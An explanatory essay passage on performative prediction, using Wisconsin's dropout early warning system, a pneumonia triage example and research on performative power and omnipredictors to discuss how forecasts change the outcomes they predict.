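*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) explains that squared error rewards accurate forecasting, while a loss of 1 − y, where y is 1 for a good outcome, does not score the prediction itself and rewards steering people towards that outcome. The paper's main example is a system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the system correctly identifies a pupil who would have dropped out, and the school's help works, the pupil graduates and the warning looks like a mistake.

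Suppose a school receives warnings about 100 pupils, of whom 30 would graduate without help.

| What the school does | Pupils who graduate | Warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Gives tutoring that works | 70 | 30% |
| Nothing | 30 | 70% |
| Gives up on these pupils | 10 | 90% |

Judging the system by its accuracy after deployment ranks these responses in exactly the wrong order. To measure how much the tutoring helped, the school has to know how many of the pupils would have graduated without it.

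### Wisconsin's early warnings

Wisconsin issued such warnings on a large scale from 2012 to 2023. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features of each middle-school pupil to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. School staff could look up each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label. The state recommended that schools attend to those pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did.

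*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils from eighth grade to the end of high school. The on-time graduation rate was 97% for pupils labelled low risk, 83% for those at moderate risk and just under 70% for those at high risk. The system therefore ranked pupils fairly well, but its scores were much too pessimistic, especially for white pupils. White pupils with a predicted chance of graduating on time of about 35% and non-white pupils with a predicted chance of about 60% both graduated about 80% of the time. A school that helped pupils in order, starting with the lowest scores, would have reached these white pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk. Warnings that helped pupils graduate would also make the scores look too pessimistic, but their estimated effect is far too small to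 explain these gaps.

The researchers estimated that effect by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoffs between labels. They included only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

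An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. A randomised trial of early warnings in 73 Midwestern schools, which Perdomo and colleagues cite, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades.

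They then asked whether schools needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on features of the pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% that each model rated most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the school-level model's group. If help raises each of these pupils' chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces about 220 extra graduates from either group of 4,400.

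This conclusion depends on help working equally well in both groups. If help instead closed 15% of the gap between a pupil's chance of graduating and 100%, it would add 5.9 percentage points in the group chosen by individual predictions and 4.8 in the school-level group. Individual predictions would then produce about a fifth more extra graduates. But the school-level group could also benefit more, since its pupils had better attendance and test scores and may be easier to help. The Wisconsin data don't show which group would benefit more, because the effects were estimated from a few thousand pupils near the cutoffs, not from those at greatest risk.

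School-level targeting overlooks struggling pupils at successful schools, but it suits measures that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Just five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The approach works well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated that a pupil's school is a strong guide to their risk of dropping out, and the researchers caution against assuming the same of places like New York City. It could also create new feedback where families choose schools, because some would probably avoid high-risk schools if the state published a list of them.

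### Steering as power

A district that wants to steer outcomes needs to know how far it can move people. In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues define the power of a firm over n people as

P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference. The power P is therefore the largest average change the firm could cause with any one action. A firm that simply fits its model to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the data.

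An investigator can't try every action, but the effect of any one of them gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the usual rate in second position. If the adverts one person sees don't affect what others click on, the search company's power over clicks is at least 0.0048. The investigator doesn't need to define the market or know what the company wants to achieve.

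The same reasoning applies to New York's trial of recommendation emails, which raised the share of pupils who ranked a recommended programme by about 6 percentage points. The city's power over that choice among the pupils in the trial is therefore probably at least 6 points, and it could be much greater because the city has stronger tools than email.

Power also depends on people's alternatives. In the earlier example of a selective school, a seat is worth 1, so families will buy up to 10 points of coaching to get one. If a second school offers a guaranteed seat worth 0.6, a seat at the first is worth only 0.4 more, so families will buy at most 4 points. The bar that admits exactly the qualified pupils then falls from 90 to 84. In one version of Hardt and colleagues' model, two firms that offer the same service and compete for the same people have no power at equilibrium. A monopoly has the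 most power when it can tailor its rule to each person.

By this measure, a school authority is close to a monopoly for families who can't move house or pay fees, but has much less power over families who can. A boundary change may therefore steer mainly the poorer families. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm. A district needs power over where children go to school to desegregate its schools, so a high value of P is a reason to look more closely at how the district uses that power.

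### What to aim for instead

A forecaster can absorb performativity by working out how people will react and publishing a forecast that will still come true. Perdomo's method does this without a model of the reaction. A forecaster can also counteract performativity, for instance by keeping a forecast private or by correcting the records it has distorted, as Ensign and colleagues proposed for predictive policing. The two responses overlap in practice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a "mitigation" view, in which forecasters counteract performativity by modelling people's responses and adjusting the model. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi contrasts this with an "appraisal" view, on which performativity is potentially good. Khosrowi is satisfied with neither, because mitigation may throw away the benefits of performativity and appraisal may let values shape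 a model in ways that damage its credibility.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), use a case from medicine to argue against absorbing performativity. In one hospital study, pneumonia patients with asthma had a low death rate because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on such records rates these patients as low-risk. If doctors relied on it to decide whom to admit, they would send patients with asthma home, and more of them would die.

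Suppose that 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 25% die at home. Suppose also that the share of patients doctors admit rises in proportion to the predicted risk and reaches 100% at a predicted risk of 20%.

| Predicted risk | Patients admitted | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% |
| 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 5% |

Only the prediction of 12.5% comes true, and it leads to more than twice as many deaths as the false prediction of 20%. Zezulka and Genin conclude that anyone who tries to absorb performativity misunderstands what such predictions are for. A hospital wants them to help doctors decide, and has no interest in accuracy for its own sake.

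They also object to steering, which here would mean publishing 20% because it saves lives. Doctors who noticed the exaggeration might start to discount the predictions, and the steering would stop working. The modeller also has to settle on a goal before choosing the number, so the prediction is no use to people who disagree about the goal.

Zezulka and Genin would instead predict what happens under each option. A doctor would learn that a patient with asthma has a 5% risk in intensive care and a 25% risk at home, and acting on these figures doesn't make either of them false. Such predictions can also show that a dispute is unnecessary. Some officials want to reserve job training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because they think it would be wasted on those at the highest risk. Others want to put the highest-risk people first. Using Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin had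 earlier found that training tended to help higher-risk people more, so putting them first narrowed the gender gap in employment prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. Predictions of risk alone wouldn't have revealed this. But estimating these effects requires records of who got which help, and Wisconsin had no systematic ones.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and judge a model entirely by its effects. They expect the optimum to move while analysts search for it, because a model in public service changes the system around it. They call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". This means comparing a model with what the organisation does now and letting officials revise its goals as conditions change. They cite a system for reducing pretrial jailing whose developers compared it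 with the rule that court services already used rather than with an ideal.

A model's effects are much harder to measure than its accuracy. In Wisconsin, the records showed clearly that the system ranked pupils by risk but left its effect on graduation uncertain. Monitoring can also reveal a problem too late. If a boundary change pushes a school past its tipping point, a district that relies on monitoring may find out only once families have started to leave, whereas it could have foreseen this by calculating the equilibrium. In explaining how to evaluate a model that changes the data used to evaluate it, De Unánue and Sobrino themselves combine continuous monitoring with a search for performatively stable points, a form of equilibrium.

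Kim and Perdomo offer the best reply from the optimisation side, which is that a planner can keep optimising and choose the goal later. Their performative omnipredictor is a single model that estimates the chance of an outcome for a person with given features under each possible decision. Each user applies their own loss function to those estimates. Suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 30% to 50% and another's from 60% to 85%. A school that values the cost of tutoring a pupil at 0.22 of a graduation would tutor only the second pupil. If it gave double weight to pupils whose chance without tutoring is below one half, it would tutor both. Schools with either goal could use the same model.

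Kim and Perdomo prove that an omnipredictor exists for any collection of bounded losses. Learning one requires data with randomly assigned decisions, but it requires no assumption about how those decisions affect outcomes. The number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of losses.

This answers much of Zezulka and Genin's complaint about steering, since the model estimates what happens under each option and doesn't build in one goal. For each loss in the collection, the resulting decisions are guaranteed to be nearly as good as those of the best rule in a comparison set, but the estimates for a particular pupil may still be wrong. An official whose goal isn't in the collection has no such guarantee. The method also assumes no spillovers between people, so a district with enough tutors could use it to decide whom to tutor, but not to decide where to draw a boundary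 or which families to steer towards a popular school.
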